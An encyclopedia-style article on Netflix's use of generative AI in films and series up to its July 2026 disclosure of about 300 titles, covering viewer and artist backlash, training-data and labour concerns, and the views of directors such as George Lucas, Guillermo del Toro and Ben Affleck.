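# Boycott calls and creative backlash after Netflix's 2026 generative AI disclosures

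## Netflix's use of generative AI before July 2026

Generative AI (GenAI) is software that learns from many examples and then produces new images, video, sound or text on instruction. Netflix has used it in productions since at least 2023, when it generated backgrounds for a three-minute Japanese cartoon. By July 2026, the company was telling investors that its creative partners had used GenAI in 300 films and series so far that year (Fortune, 2026). Some critics responded by calling for a boycott. Artists had already made the main objections in 2023, and by May 2025 viewers were threatening to cancel their subscriptions over AI.

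### What the software does in a production

In July 2026, Netflix named crowd scenes as one of its uses of generative AI, according to Fortune. For example, a series might need a footballer running out in front of a full stadium when the production has only a pitch, an actor and a few dozen extras.

Before filming, a concept artist draws how the stadium should look. The director then uses rough images or animation, called pre-visualization, to plan where the camera goes and how many seats will be in the shot. GenAI can turn a written description or a sketch into a batch of finished-looking pictures, usually within minutes. The director picks one, asks for changes and tries again. None of these pictures has to appear on screen.

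A production filming in a stadium can hire a crowd or leave the seats empty and fill them later. Hiring a crowd is the more expensive option and is hard to organize, fxguide notes in an article on stadium commercials. Some productions avoid the stadium and film the actor in front of a wall of LED screens displaying the background. Productions have also begun using generative AI to make these backgrounds, according to LBB, an advertising trade site.

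Most of the labour comes in post-production, the work done after filming. This includes editing, sound, colour and visual effects (VFX), which are images that artists add to the footage or change in it. Artists have long used conventional effects to fill stadiums with spectators. In Studio Daily's *The Mill Redesigns Stadium, Adds 2D and Massive Crowds* (2009), the effects company The Mill described a commercial in which real people could fill only a small part of the stands. Its artists added two-dimensional crowds to most of the shots. For four harder ones, including two in which the camera runs along behind a performer, they used Massive, a program that simulates a crowd as many separate figures, each reacting to its surroundings. Such work can require extensive preparation. For another sports commercial, fxguide reports, the effects company a52 collected data on set in five cities over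 ten days of filming.

A compositor then joins the pieces. One compositor, Whiteson, listed the steps for the website of Unreal Engine, a 3D graphics program. The compositor tracks the camera's movement so that the added spectators stay in their seats, removes any plain-coloured backdrop, traces around the player frame by frame (rotoscoping), copies pieces of crowd into the gaps, and blends in haze so that everything appears to be in the same atmosphere. Whiteson called the work tedious and gets asked to do it four or five times a year.

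The AI method is shorter. *Turn an empty stadium into a packed crowd with AI VFX*, a tutorial from Beeble, which sells such a tool, starts with footage of a player in an empty stadium. The user generates a background with full stands, cuts the player out of the original footage, and runs a program that matches the player to the new surroundings. Nobody films, models or animates the spectators, but a person still has to choose the crowd and catch errors such as smeared faces or supporters whose shirts change between shots.

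The time this saves is harder to estimate because the people quoting figures are often selling something. Gaia Lecis chose a wholly digital stadium crowd as the test case for a 2025 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *AI-Driven Workflow for Optimizing the Crowd Generation process in the VFX industry*, because the usual methods take so much manual work. An executive at the effects company Crafty Apes told the trade magazine VFX Voice that machine learning speeds up the work drastically and cuts its cost. The executive's list included rotoscoping and de-aging, so it mixed tools that generate images with tools that only separate parts of existing ones, and the word "AI" commonly covers both. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study that compared news coverage from the first half of 2025 with interviews with VFX workers, identified "hype and hyperbole" as one of four recurring patterns.

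### *The Dog & The Boy*, 2023

Netflix Japan released *The Dog & The Boy*, a short about a robot dog and its owner, on YouTube on 31 January 2023. Netflix's Anime Creators' Base, a workshop in the company's Tokyo office, made it with the animation house Wit Studio and the AI company Rinna. According to Artnet News, which cited an explanatory video attached to the film, an artist sketched each background landscape by hand, Rinna's software added colour and texture, and an artist then revised the result by hand, refining the light.

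The credits of *The Dog & The Boy* listed the background designer as "AI (+Human)". Rafael Antonio Pineda (2023) pointed out in *WIT Studio Produces 'The Dog & The Boy' Anime Short* that they named the editor, the colour supervisor and the AI company, but not the person who drew the concept art and did the final touch-ups.

People were angriest about Netflix Japan's explanation on Twitter that the film was an experiment to help an industry with a labour shortage. Nicholas Gordon (2023) reported in *Netflix says it used A.I. to draw backgrounds in its latest anime* that artists accused Netflix of trying to avoid paying people and blaming a lack of talent. Hamish Steele, creator of an animated series for Netflix, tweeted that it was "not something to be proud of". In Popular Science's *Netflix used AI-generated images in anime short. Artists are not having it*, the illustrator Michael Kupperman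 called it grim that the economy needs art but can never pay artists enough.

Japan's animation industry was short of artists and paid them badly. Wit Studio's president had called the lack of animators "a real crisis" in 2022. Gordon cites an estimate of around 200 animators for a single title, and illustrators earning as little as $200 a month. A 2024 report by a Japanese industry association, summarised by DW, found that hourly rates below the country's minimum wage were common. Such low pay will leave an industry short of people, so the objectors had a point when they said that higher wages would be the more obvious remedy. Netflix had been paying for a training academy with Wit Studio since 2021, as Pineda notes, but its graduates were to draw the in-between frames of movement, which is a different job from painting backgrounds.

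Netflix and the film's director, Ryōtarō Makihara, defended the project on creative grounds. Makihara said it was a way to learn how to concentrate on portraying people while AI helped with other material, according to Anime Corner's *Netflix, WIT Studio Release The Dog and The Boy Anime Short*. Taiki Sakurai, Netflix's chief producer for anime, told Gordon that the Creators' Base gives its partners tools they might not otherwise have.

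Artists also complained about training data. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had been trained on pictures collected from the internet without the artists' consent, and three artists had just sued over it. Sebastián Bisbal, a Chilean animator, was guessing when he told Popular Science that it was easy to assume someone had simply typed in a request for a landscape in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Sakurai later said that the software had used only 5,000 to 6,000 backgrounds from Netflix's own productions. That would answer the complaint about scraped images, unless the underlying model had already been trained on them, but it does not establish whether the painters of those backgrounds had agreed.

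### Advertisements and *El Eternauta*, 2025

The next dispute was about advertising. In May 2025 Amy Reinhard, Netflix's president of advertising, told advertisers that the company planned to use AI to match commercials to whatever the viewer was watching. The new formats were due in 2026 for subscribers on the cheapest plan, and would appear during the usual breaks and when someone pressed pause. In *Netflix viewers threaten to cancel subscriptions over new AI feature*, James Moorhouse (2025) collected social media reactions for the British site LADbible, including one person's comment, "Guess it's time to cancel the subscription."

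The article is weak evidence of a revolt. Of the handful of commenters in it, one clearly talked of cancelling Netflix because of AI. Another said they would "never subscribe again", but may not have been a subscriber, and a third was thinking of dropping every streaming service and buying DVDs. LADbible has also run much the same headline about an unpopular Netflix update and about films that some subscribers could not watch. The comments prove only that some people held this opinion. Two months later Greg Peters, one of Netflix's two chief executives, told analysts that retention was stable, but he gave no number, and the AI-made advertisements had not arrived yet.

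On 17 July 2025 Netflix disclosed that it had used generative AI in *El Eternauta* (*The Eternaut*), a six-episode Argentine science fiction series about the survivors of a toxic snowfall. The disclosure came on an earnings call, after an analyst asked whether generative AI would do more for revenue or for costs. In that day's shareholder letter, Netflix (2025) counted the series among its hits, with 29 million views, but did not mention AI in connection with it. According to Entrepreneur's *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show*, the series had reached the service on 30 April, eleven weeks earlier. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, later described this as a "gotcha" approach, in which executives mention the AI only after the fact.

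Ted Sarandos, the other chief executive, gave the details in Netflix's *FQ2 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025). The makers of the series wanted a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, and Eyeline, a group inside Netflix's own effects house, worked with them to produce it using AI tools. Sarandos said that they finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with conventional tools, and that the conventional cost "just wouldn't have been feasible" for a show on that budget. He also called it the first GenAI final footage (footage that the audience sees, as opposed to planning material) in a Netflix original series or film.

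Sarandos gave no hours or costs to support the tenfold figure and did not explain how it was calculated. If the production could never have afforded the conventional version, nobody made it, and the figure compares real work with an estimate. It may still be about right, but it covers only one sequence and came from the company that owns the effects house.

The claim to be first is narrower than the headlines suggested. *The Dog & The Boy* had AI-generated images in every shot, but Netflix had released it on YouTube. *Netflix fans fume as platform 'employs AI' for the first time ever* (Slavin, 2025) notes that Netflix had also already used AI in a documentary to imitate the voice of Gabby Petito, a murder victim, reading from her own journal and messages. This was audio, so it did not count as footage.

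Sarandos told the analysts that AI would help creators make films and series "better, not just cheaper", and described the use of the tools as real people doing real work. The trade publication VFX Voice lends this some support, describing the process on *El Eternauta* as "highly guided by artists". Most of the viewers Slavin quotes were hostile. One complained of paying for a subscription and sitting through advertisements for "ai slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI-made material, and another thought AI cannot put feeling into anything. At least one was curious to see how the shot had turned out.

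Simone Ferriani, a professor of entrepreneurship, argued in Bayes Business School's *Netflix's AI moment* that once a tool has proved that it saves money, a cost-conscious business like entertainment will be tempted to replace people with it, whatever the business said at the start. The collapse in *El Eternauta* fits this argument poorly, because on Sarandos's account the production had no budget for conventional artists. But the same tool works just as well on shots the production could have afforded. Ferriani also asked who owns a sequence that an AI tool helped to make, and whether the tools had been trained on copyrighted work. Ferriani did not oppose the technology, and compared it with the printing press and the camera.

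In its shareholder letter of 21 October 2025, Netflix (2025) reported that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2*, an Adam Sandler comedy, had used GenAI to make characters look younger in the opening flashback. They combined it with other machine learning and with volumetric capture, which records a performer in three dimensions. The producers of *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish series, had used GenAI much earlier in the process, to try out wardrobe and set designs in pre-visualization. GenAI's output appeared on screen in the comedy, but the only use the letter reported for the series was in planning. Netflix listed both under the same heading, along with a new search feature, translated promotional material and AI-made advertising, and said it had issued guidance on AI to its production partners. Cartoon Brew reported that Netflix was also merging Eyeline with Scanline, its other effects unit.

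### INKubator, 2026

All of these projects had added GenAI to otherwise conventional productions, but INKubator, an animation unit that came to light in May 2026, was built around it. In *Netflix's new INKubator studio will produce animated shorts with AI*, Janko Roettgers reported that job listings and LinkedIn profiles suggested the unit had started quietly in March under Serrena Iyer, a Netflix strategist who had earlier worked at DreamWorks Animation. In the listings, Netflix called INKubator a "GenAI-native animation studio". Roettgers thought it went much further than InterPositive, the post-production AI company that Netflix had bought from Ben Affleck earlier in the year.

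According to the listings, Netflix wanted to start with short films and specials. But the head of technology would have to support several productions at once and prepare for longer work, and Cartoon Brew quotes another listing that mentions "feature-quality content". Netflix planned to use GenAI at every stage, from development to post-production.

Netflix confirmed the unit only after the press had found it, and described it in softer terms. It told Cartoon Brew that the unit was an "artist-led animation incubator" for new stories based on properties it already owned, where creators could try new tools alongside traditional practices. Its main animation division, Netflix Animation Studios, would keep using traditional techniques. The two descriptions of the unit can both be accurate, since artists can lead a studio whose pictures come largely from a model, but they leave open how many artists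 it would need.

Critics focused on that point. Cartoon Brew expected many artists and labour advocates to see it as a direct threat to unionised animation work. No Film School's *Netflix is Building an AI Animation Studio... Should We Be Worried?* treated the lost jobs as a real harm, but acknowledged that cheaper animation might lead to more films and so more work later, and that a large run of shorts would need many artists. On 15 May, before INKubator had released anything, the technology magazine Stuff (2026) called the unit's future output "gen-AI slop".

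Users of X said much the same, according to Moneywise's *Netflix will launch an AI animation studio*, and a Reddit user predicted that subscribers would skip anything labelled as AI. The article also cites stronger evidence than these posts, a survey of just over 1,000 people by the polling firm YouGov and the media-monitoring company Meltwater. The survey found that 51% were not excited about a future with generative AI. For entertainment, 53% favoured AI-generated content and about two in five opposed it, yet respondents were overwhelmingly uncomfortable with AI being used to create video and audio. Because Netflix sells video and audio, it is hard to know which of these views subscribers would act on.

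## George Lucas and the disagreement among filmmakers

Filmmakers were also arguing about generative AI, and in the summer of 2026 much of the attention went to George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*. Lucas told the arts magazine A Rabbit's Foot that AI makes films much easier to make and that "there's nothing you can do about it". News sites began reporting the interview widely on 14 July, two days before Netflix told shareholders about its 300 titles, so he was not replying to Netflix or its critics. If he is right, though, cancelling a subscription over AI is probably a waste of effort.

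### The interview

*The Last Picture Show*, Andy Hazel's interview with Lucas in A Rabbit's Foot, is mainly about the Lucas Museum of Narrative Art, which was due to open in Los Angeles in September. Two paragraphs near the end cover AI. Lucas had been teasing friends who refuse to shoot digitally, and he teased opponents of AI in the same way. He compared them to someone who responds to the first cars by saying, "I believe the horse and the buggy is really where it's at." This person complains that cars break down, need fuel and will soon become tanks that kill people. Lucas replied that nothing can be done about it. "That's progress, it's the future," he said. He did not use the word "unstoppable", which is a paraphrase.

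When Hazel pushed him on the risks, Lucas answered that AI can detect a fake and work out where it came from. "Humans can't, we're not that smart," he said. He also said that people are responsible for what they say and do, and that anyone who does something illegal should be punished. The A.V. Club objected that many people are quickly learning to spot AI images. Even a perfect detector would only address deception, and wouldn't help a background painter who lost a job to an image that everybody knows is AI-generated.

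It is unclear when Lucas made these remarks. Hazel sets the conversation in Cannes, "not long after" Lucas received an honorary Palme d'Or, a career award from the film festival there. Film Stories' *George Lucas on AI* dates the conversation to May 2026, but Lucas received the award in May 2024, according to the Lucas Museum's *George Lucas Receives Honorary Palme d'Or at the 77th Festival de Cannes* (2024). Hazel also mentions that the museum will open in less than a year, so Hazel must still have been writing after September 2025. The quotations may therefore be two years older than the article, from a time when AI video was much cruder. Lucas has held this view since at least 2024. In the week of the award, he told the French outlet Brut that AI was "inevitable" and that opposing it was like sticking with horses, as Bold Entrance's *George Lucas Thinks Filmmakers Need to Embrace Artificial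 Intelligence* (2024) reported.

Reporters disagreed about how strongly Lucas supported AI. The headline of SuperHeroHype's *'It's the Future'* (2026) described him as "strongly" endorsing it, and the summary of Euronews' *Star Wars creator George Lucas says AI is 'the future' of filmmaking* (2026) joked that someone had "turned to the dark side". Film Stories thought he was more resigned to AI than endorsing it. That reading seems too generous because "progress" is a word of praise, but Lucas never said which uses he would welcome. The A.V. Club pointed out that uses of AI range from the voice software in *The Brutalist* to regenerating an entire blockbuster, and that people will feel differently about each.

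### Is resistance pointless?

Lucas argues that there is no point in resisting AI because it makes films easier to make and people who resist a useful technology lose.

The first step is fairly well supported, at least for directors. Netflix says *El Eternauta* used AI to create a collapsing building that the production could not otherwise have afforded. Lucas could also have added that a director who needs less money has fewer executives to persuade. At Cannes in 2024, he complained that it is very hard to get a deal for an unfamiliar idea because the big studios want something like what they have already seen, as Fortune (2024) reported.

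Film Stories was more doubtful, noting that AI footage still looked not quite real and cost so much to generate that OpenAI had scrapped Sora, its video project. These are real faults, but engineers tend to fix such faults, as they did with the breakdowns of early cars. How the work is divided between AI and artists matters more. Bilali Mack, an effects supervisor who worked on *The Flash*, feared that studios would generate a rough version of a shot and then ask effects artists to make it perfect. Mack quoted a trade saying that the last 10% of a shot takes 90% of the time. If so, AI might do the quick part and leave artists with the slow one.

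The second step rests on a single example, and Lucas chose one whose outcome he already knew. In *George Lucas Is Latest and Least-Surprising Director To Praise AI*, on the entertainment site Pajiba, Sanford (2026) offered 3-D as a counterexample. People had called it the next stage of cinema a little over a decade earlier, but it has barely advanced since. Sanford had just taken his children to a 3-D film, but only because that screening was less crowded. 3-D survived as an option but came nowhere near replacing ordinary films.

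3-D shows that a heavily promoted technology doesn't always win, but it is a poor guide to what will happen with AI. Audiences could see 3-D and decide whether they liked it. They may not notice an AI-generated crowd, and the producer saves money either way. Film Stories argued more carefully that generative AI's dominance will not be so inevitable if audiences stay away from films *visibly* made with it, but this leaves out the uses nobody can see.

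In *'He's an analog man in a digital AI world'*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that ticket sales for Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* matched its $250 million budget in three days, and that the film was made without the AI cost cutting spreading through the industry. Ticket sales are not profit, since cinemas keep a share and marketing costs extra, and very few directors can get $250 million. The film shows that a production can succeed without AI, but it is weak evidence about a mid-budget series whose makers have to choose between a generated shot and no shot.

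The third step is the weakest. Even if AI spreads everywhere, it does not follow that nobody can do anything about it. Cars spread everywhere, and governments responded with driving licences, speed limits and seat belts. Lucas seems to accept this, because he wants people punished when they do something illegal, and somebody has to decide what is illegal. Digital Camera World's *I grew up idolizing George Lucas* asked for this middle ground, in which AI exists and people do something about it. It objected to generators built by scraping existing work regardless of copyright, but not to AI in general.

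Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) makes a similar argument from history. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and their name has become an insult for anyone afraid of technology. According to the Brookings commentary, they were actually worried about the concentration of control and the machines' effect on people. It recommends that the public not let corporations dictate how AI is used. Someone can hold this view while agreeing with Lucas that AI is here to stay.

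Two people at Cannes in May 2026 came close to that combination, according to the Daily Herald's *Tool or threat?*, an Associated Press report. Thierry Frémaux, the festival's artistic director, did not ban AI from the selection, but said that the festival stood with everyone whose job it might harm and that the matter "requires legislation". Demi Moore, an actor on the jury, said that fighting AI "is a battle we will lose". Film Stories quotes her conclusion that people should look for ways to work with it. This is more useful than Lucas's shrug, because people who work with AI can still bargain over how it is used.

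Lucas's word "progress" also implies that the change is good, which his comparison does not support. Sanford wrote that cars "suck", that people are forced to rely on them, and that lobbyists obstruct walkable towns and public transport. He agrees with Lucas that cars became dominant, but he thinks the result was bad and expects the same of AI in film.

### What Lucas's own history adds

The best reason to take Lucas's forecast seriously is that he has been right about new film technology before. He founded the effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) in 1975 to make *Star Wars*. ILM began with miniatures and other practical methods, as PetaPixel's *George Lucas Says 'There's Nothing You Can Do About AI'* (2026) recounts, and later pioneered digital effects. His *Attack of the Clones* was the first Hollywood blockbuster shot entirely on digital cameras, according to Digital Camera World.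 Film Stories credits his early move to digital with leading almost the whole industry away from celluloid within a few years.

But Lucas helped bring about the change he had predicted. He paid for the equipment, made films with it and argued with people who preferred the old way. Sanford recalls a story told by Vince Gilligan, the creator of *Breaking Bad*, in which Lucas heard that Gilligan still shot on film and lectured him on why digital was simpler and cheaper. It is odd that someone who did so much to push the industry toward digital would conclude that people have no influence over where it goes. Not everyone followed him, either. Nolan shot *The Odyssey* entirely on IMAX 70mm film, according to a feature from Goldsmiths, a London university.

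The move from miniatures to digital effects also left many effects workers without work, including many at ILM, according to Bold Entrance. Some retrained and others retired. Lucas did not mention them in the passage on AI. Sanford thought Lucas could leave them out because AI will not take his own job. Sanford expects studios to use the technology as an excuse to hire fewer people, until two or three people decide everything in film and television. The data blog FlowingData asked whether Lucas would say the same if he were still making films.

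In PC Gamer's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like rejecting cars*, Joshua Wolens thought Lucas's record with new technology was mixed. It made the original *Star Wars* trilogy groundbreaking, but the later prequels put actors in front of effects that were not ready. He also found laughable a display of AI-generated "aliens" from Lucasfilm, Lucas's old company, about a year earlier. Lucas had sold *Star Wars* to Disney in 2012, so the display is weak evidence of his judgement.

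Wolens's more important objection was about training data. He wrote that companies built AI by "more-or-less stealing" enormous amounts of human work, while a digital camera is just a camera. The comparison with cars fails here because carmakers did not need to copy coachmen's work to replace them. Lucas told Hazel, "Whatever you do, you should be recognised." It is unclear whether he meant that people should get credit or that they should not be able to hide. If he meant credit, the artists whose pictures were used to train the models have a claim to it, and so does the uncredited background artist on *The Dog & The Boy*.

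Gizmodo's *George Lucas Is Pro AI, Which Shouldn't Be a Surprise* made a different distinction, arguing that humans used the computers at ILM, whereas AI takes the work out of human hands. That is true of only some uses of AI. An artist who generates 20 crowds, picks one and repairs the faces is still using a computer, but has given up many small decisions. Gizmodo also asked whether today's filmmakers can be trusted to be as responsible as Lucas wants. Lucas offered no reason to think so beyond the threat of punishment.

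### Del Toro and Gilligan

Guillermo del Toro opposes using generative AI. In October 2025, while promoting *Frankenstein*, which he made for Netflix, he told an NPR interviewer that he was not interested in the technology and never would be, according to Michigan Public's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI* (2025). He was 61 and hoped to stay uninterested "until I croak". He had also replied "I'd rather die" to a recent email asking for his stance on AI.

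Guillermo del Toro was talking about his own work and did not tell other directors what to do. He said his wider concern was "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". He had wanted Victor Frankenstein to resemble the "tech bros" in some ways, creating something without considering the consequences, and thought everyone should pause and consider where they were going.

At Cannes in May 2026, del Toro complained that "they tell us everything is useless to resist" and say that an app can make art, as TheWrap's *Cannes* reported. He said this about two months before Lucas's interview appeared, so he was not responding to it. His remarks do not contradict Lucas's forecast, because he made no forecast of his own. He said that there is hope if people "can just leave a mark". For him, resistance is worth something even if the technology spreads anyway. Lucas judges resistance only by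 whether it succeeds, so his argument does not address that view.

Vince Gilligan objects mainly to AI's training data, power consumption and owners, rather than to the quality of its pictures. In November 2025 he called AI the "most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine" in the world and blamed the very rich people behind it, according to The Express Tribune (2025). He had earlier said that he would never use AI, according to Gizmodo. He also put the line "This show was made by humans" in the end credits of his series *Pluribus*. Apple, which released the series, invests heavily in AI. Like del Toro, Gilligan was working for a company whose plans he disliked and had enough standing to say so, but an effects artist on a short contract would be taking a much bigger risk.

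### Affleck's case for AI as a tool

Ben Affleck, the actor and director, has made the most detailed case on the other side. He also had a financial interest, because he founded the AI company InterPositive and sold it to Netflix. But on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, he doubted that AI could produce meaningful writing or create a whole film from nothing, according to the production company Beverly Boy. That month he also described AI as a tool like visual effects, as Fox News reported, and argued that existing laws already protect an artist's likeness.

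Affleck accepts AI for the technical work around a performance. In his statement in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, he said that he had studied the early AI models in 2022 and found that they did not capture aspects of filmmaking such as the way a lens distorts a scene or light moves across it. His team then filmed its own dataset on a soundstage and trained a model on it. The model deals with problems like missing shots, wrong lighting and backgrounds that need replacing. Affleck said that the team had deliberately kept its datasets small and focused them on filmmaking techniques rather than performances. He wrote that judgement takes decades to build and is something "only people can have".

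A production can also feed the system its own dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting. TheWrap contrasted this with how the large AI companies scrape publicly available media regardless of who owns it. If the tools work as described, this approach largely answers Wolens and Gilligan on training data, but Affleck did not say whether the model was trained from scratch or adapted from one that somebody else had trained on other people's work.

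Affleck's answer on jobs is much weaker. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tools remove the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in the way of filmmaking. Directors may well see that work as an obstacle, but compositors make their living from it. Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 Affleck talked about AI improving backgrounds and perhaps making two seasons of *House of the Dragon* possible in a year, but also warned that visual effects work would suffer. His later statement for Netflix promised to protect human creativity "and the people behind it", but did not repeat the warning.

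### Where other directors draw the line

Most directors who spoke about AI in 2026 accepted some uses of it. Martin Scorsese joined Black Forest Labs, an AI image company, as an adviser, which shocked some people in film, according to PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026). But he described using AI for storyboards, the drawings of shots made before filming. He had drawn his own for 70 years and had always struggled to show his cast and crew what was in his head. In a statement quoted by Consequence, he said the tool helped with this and was faster, and that "time costs money". Many directors pay artists to draw their storyboards, though, and those artists would not see this as a minor use.

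*Oscar Directors*, an article on the critic Emanuel Levy's website, notes that Scorsese compared AI with the 3D he used in *Hugo* and the de-aging in *The Irishman*. He did not argue that AI is inevitable, and the comparison would be weak support for that claim given 3D's decline. He said only that people should be open to how cinema "can evolve".

Steven Soderbergh went further and used Meta's AI programs to create surreal images for *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, a documentary built around a recorded conversation and shown at Cannes in May 2026. The Associated Press reported that most critics there were scornful. Soderbergh said that someone with creative credibility ought to go "full-metal AI" on a project to see how people react, and that he did not yet know where his own line was. This is an argument for experimenting with AI, even if the result fails. Meta was also a partner of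 the festival that year, so the warmer mood towards AI described in TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* had some financial backing.

Peter Jackson, who directed *The Lord of the Rings*, said at the same festival that he did not dislike AI at all and that it was "no different from other special effects". The comparison holds for what the audience sees, but it doesn't address Wolens's objection, because building a miniature castle doesn't require copying other artists' films. James Gray, another director with a film at Cannes, called AI a very helpful tool in some cases, but did not think it would come close to the human soul even in our children's lifetimes.

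Nolan's position is less clear than his reputation suggests. Dawn reported that on 14 July 2026, the day the Lucas story began to spread, he told the French journalist Hugo Travers that AI was a Trojan horse made of glass, in which everybody can see what is going on. He has also said that the public has "thoroughly rejected" AI, according to an AFP report published in the Oman Observer as *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*. That claim is too strong, since the same report notes that millions of people use chatbots, and a small majority in the YouGov and Meltwater survey favoured AI-generated content in entertainment. His remark about the contempt many young people have for "AI slop" is better supported.

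Yet Nolan expects AI to produce useful "imaging tools" for filmmakers. He calls the idea that it will replace human beings and human creativity wholesale "nonsense", and Affleck and Gray more or less agree. He wants people to be sceptical about the motives of the technology's suppliers because he thinks that is how to get the best out of it. He is also president of the Directors Guild of America, the directors' union. IBTimes UK's *Christopher Nolan Warns AI Is Creating a 'Creative Nightmare' for Copyright* reports second-hand that he has pushed for directors to be paid directly when studios license their work as training data. A union that asks for this is assuming that AI companies will keep using films and is negotiating the price.

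## What Netflix disclosed in July 2026

In its shareholder letter of 16 July 2026, Netflix (2026) said that "roughly 300" titles had used GenAI workflows so far that year. This figure covered its productions as a whole, whereas the directors had mostly talked about their own films. Post-production had "the largest concentration of work", according to the letter. Netflix said it was increasingly using the tools to make higher-quality work, faster and for less money than traditional methods allow.

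The passage on production is five sentences long and sits between a paragraph about better search and one about tools for advertisers. Netflix was writing for investors, whose main worry that day was slowing revenue growth. This helps explain why the company put so much weight on speed and cost, which many viewers and artists would find the least attractive part of the announcement. Netflix's shares fell in after-hours trading.

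Netflix offered no evidence for the claim about quality. Elsewhere in the letter, it defined quality as how much members enjoy and love a title. On the earnings call, Greg Peters said the company would not explain in detail how it measures this because it considers those details a competitive advantage, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). So if Netflix has compared AI-assisted titles with others, nobody outside the company can check the result.

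Netflix also wrote that its partners' use of GenAI was "scaling quickly", but it had not published a total for 2025 or any earlier year to compare with the 300. In the Cartoon Brew report *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, Lang (2026) called the figure a significant jump from the handful of examples that Netflix had discussed before. Use has very probably grown, but some of the jump comes from Netflix choosing to disclose more.

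### What the 300 counts

Netflix counts each film or series as one title, so a five-part documentary counts once. The company said it had used AI in 300 titles but did not say how many were films and how many were series.

A GenAI workflow is any production process that includes a generative AI tool, and Netflix has published no minimum amount of use, so its figure of 300 works does not mean that AI made them. On the plain meaning of the phrase, a series could count because a costume designer generated ten pictures of a coat to show the director, even if a tailor then made something different. It would count the same as a series with a generated battle in every episode. Netflix had already grouped these two kinds of use in October 2025, when it listed the wardrobe tests for *Billionaires' Bunker* with the younger faces in *Happy Gilmore 2*.

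Some of the 300 titles may not have been released yet. The letter dates the AI work to 2026 but doesn't give release dates for the titles. A film that was in post-production in June might reach the service in 2027, while a series released in January probably had its effects finished in 2025 and might not be counted. Dividing the 300 by the number of titles Netflix released in the first half of the year therefore doesn't give the share of those releases that used AI.

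News reports also changed the wording slightly. The headline on Lang's article turned "roughly 300" into "nearly 300", which suggests a number just below it. Gerut's Fortune report, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (2026), dropped the "roughly". Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026) quoted Netflix's sentence exactly. Lang also reported that "most" of the work was in post-production, which is a natural reading, though the largest concentration of the work could be less than half of it. Netflix was describing where the work took place, so its statement does not show how many of the 300 titles have AI-generated images on screen.

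The most important missing number is how many titles Netflix and its partners had in production. Without it, it is hard to tell from the 300 titles that used GenAI whether AI is now normal at Netflix or still the exception. They would be half of a hypothetical total of 600, but only a fifth of 1,500. The true total is probably large, since the company says it produces films and series in more than 50 countries.

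Netflix did not list the tools either. On the call, Ted Sarandos named three sources of them: InterPositive, the effects group Eyeline, and "our animation lab". He did not say how many titles had used tools from each source, or how many had used software from outside companies. This matters to the complaint about training data because someone who objects to models trained on scraped pictures may not object to a model trained on footage that its owners filmed themselves, and the 300 titles could include many made with each kind.

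Netflix did not publish a full list of the 300 productions. Lang pointed out that it identified no animated ones, and he thought the figure might make some people sceptical of its promise that Netflix Animation Studios would keep using traditional techniques. Only a full list could settle that. A reasonable objection to listing only the titles is that a production that generated a single sketch would attract the same anger as one that generated a whole army. Netflix could avoid this by saying what each production used AI for. Without such a list, subscribers who dislike generative AI can only avoid the three titles Netflix named, guess about the rest, or cancel the service.

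### The three named productions

Netflix wrote that *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States had used GenAI for "highly complex sequences". Its examples were enhanced crowds, historical battles and "worldbuilding establishing shots", which are wide views that show where a scene takes place. It listed these examples together, without saying which production each came from.

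*Brasil 70* is the easiest to match with the crowds. It is a scripted miniseries about the Brazilian football team that won the 1970 World Cup, with Lucas Agrícola as Pelé. According to Netflix's *Rodrigo Santoro, Bruno Mazzeo, and Lucas Agrícola Will Star in 'Brasil 70'*, the company made the series with the production company O2 Filmes, filmed in Brazil and Mexico, and wanted to re-create standout plays from the tournament. Those scenes need full stadiums with spectators dressed for 1970, which would be very expensive to stage.

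Eyeline did this work. The Art of VFX's *Eyeline Studios Reveals the Invisible VFX Behind Netflix’s Brazil 70* introduces a behind-the-scenes film in which the effects supervisor, Craig Wentworth, explains how the team re-created the stadiums and built massive digital crowds. Effects companies were filling stadiums with digital crowds long before generative AI, so the crowds in *Brasil 70* were not necessarily made with it. Some probably were, given what Netflix told shareholders, but the company did not say which.

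POV Magazine's *What Place Does Artificial Intelligence Have in Documentaries* mistakenly called the drama *Brasil 70* a docuseries. The difference matters because a viewer who sees an actor playing Pelé already knows that the match is a reconstruction, but could mistake a generated crowd in a documentary for a record of who was there.

Netflix did not tell shareholders what AI had made in *Glory*. Netflix's *Revenge, Rage and Redemption* describes the series as a thriller set in the boxing world of Haryana, a state in northern India, that begins with the mysterious death of an Olympic hopeful. Netflix scheduled it for 1 May. The boxing setting makes enhanced crowds a fair guess, and a historical battle seems unlikely.

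The battles are almost certainly from *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary about the American Revolution and the first presidency. Brian Knappenberger directed it, and Netflix released it on 24 June, shortly before the 250th anniversary of American independence. It combines re-enactments, in which Martin Sheen plays George Washington, with interviews of historians and politicians, including Hillary Clinton and Mike Pence.

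Netflix promoted the series without mentioning AI. Netflix Tudum's *The American Experiment Marks The Nation’s 250th Anniversary* (2026), an article on the company's fan site, names dozens of interviewees and warns viewers about war re-enactments and archival footage of political violence, but it doesn't mention generated images. Netflix told shareholders about those images 22 days after the release, much as it had waited until an earnings call to disclose the AI footage in *El Eternauta*.

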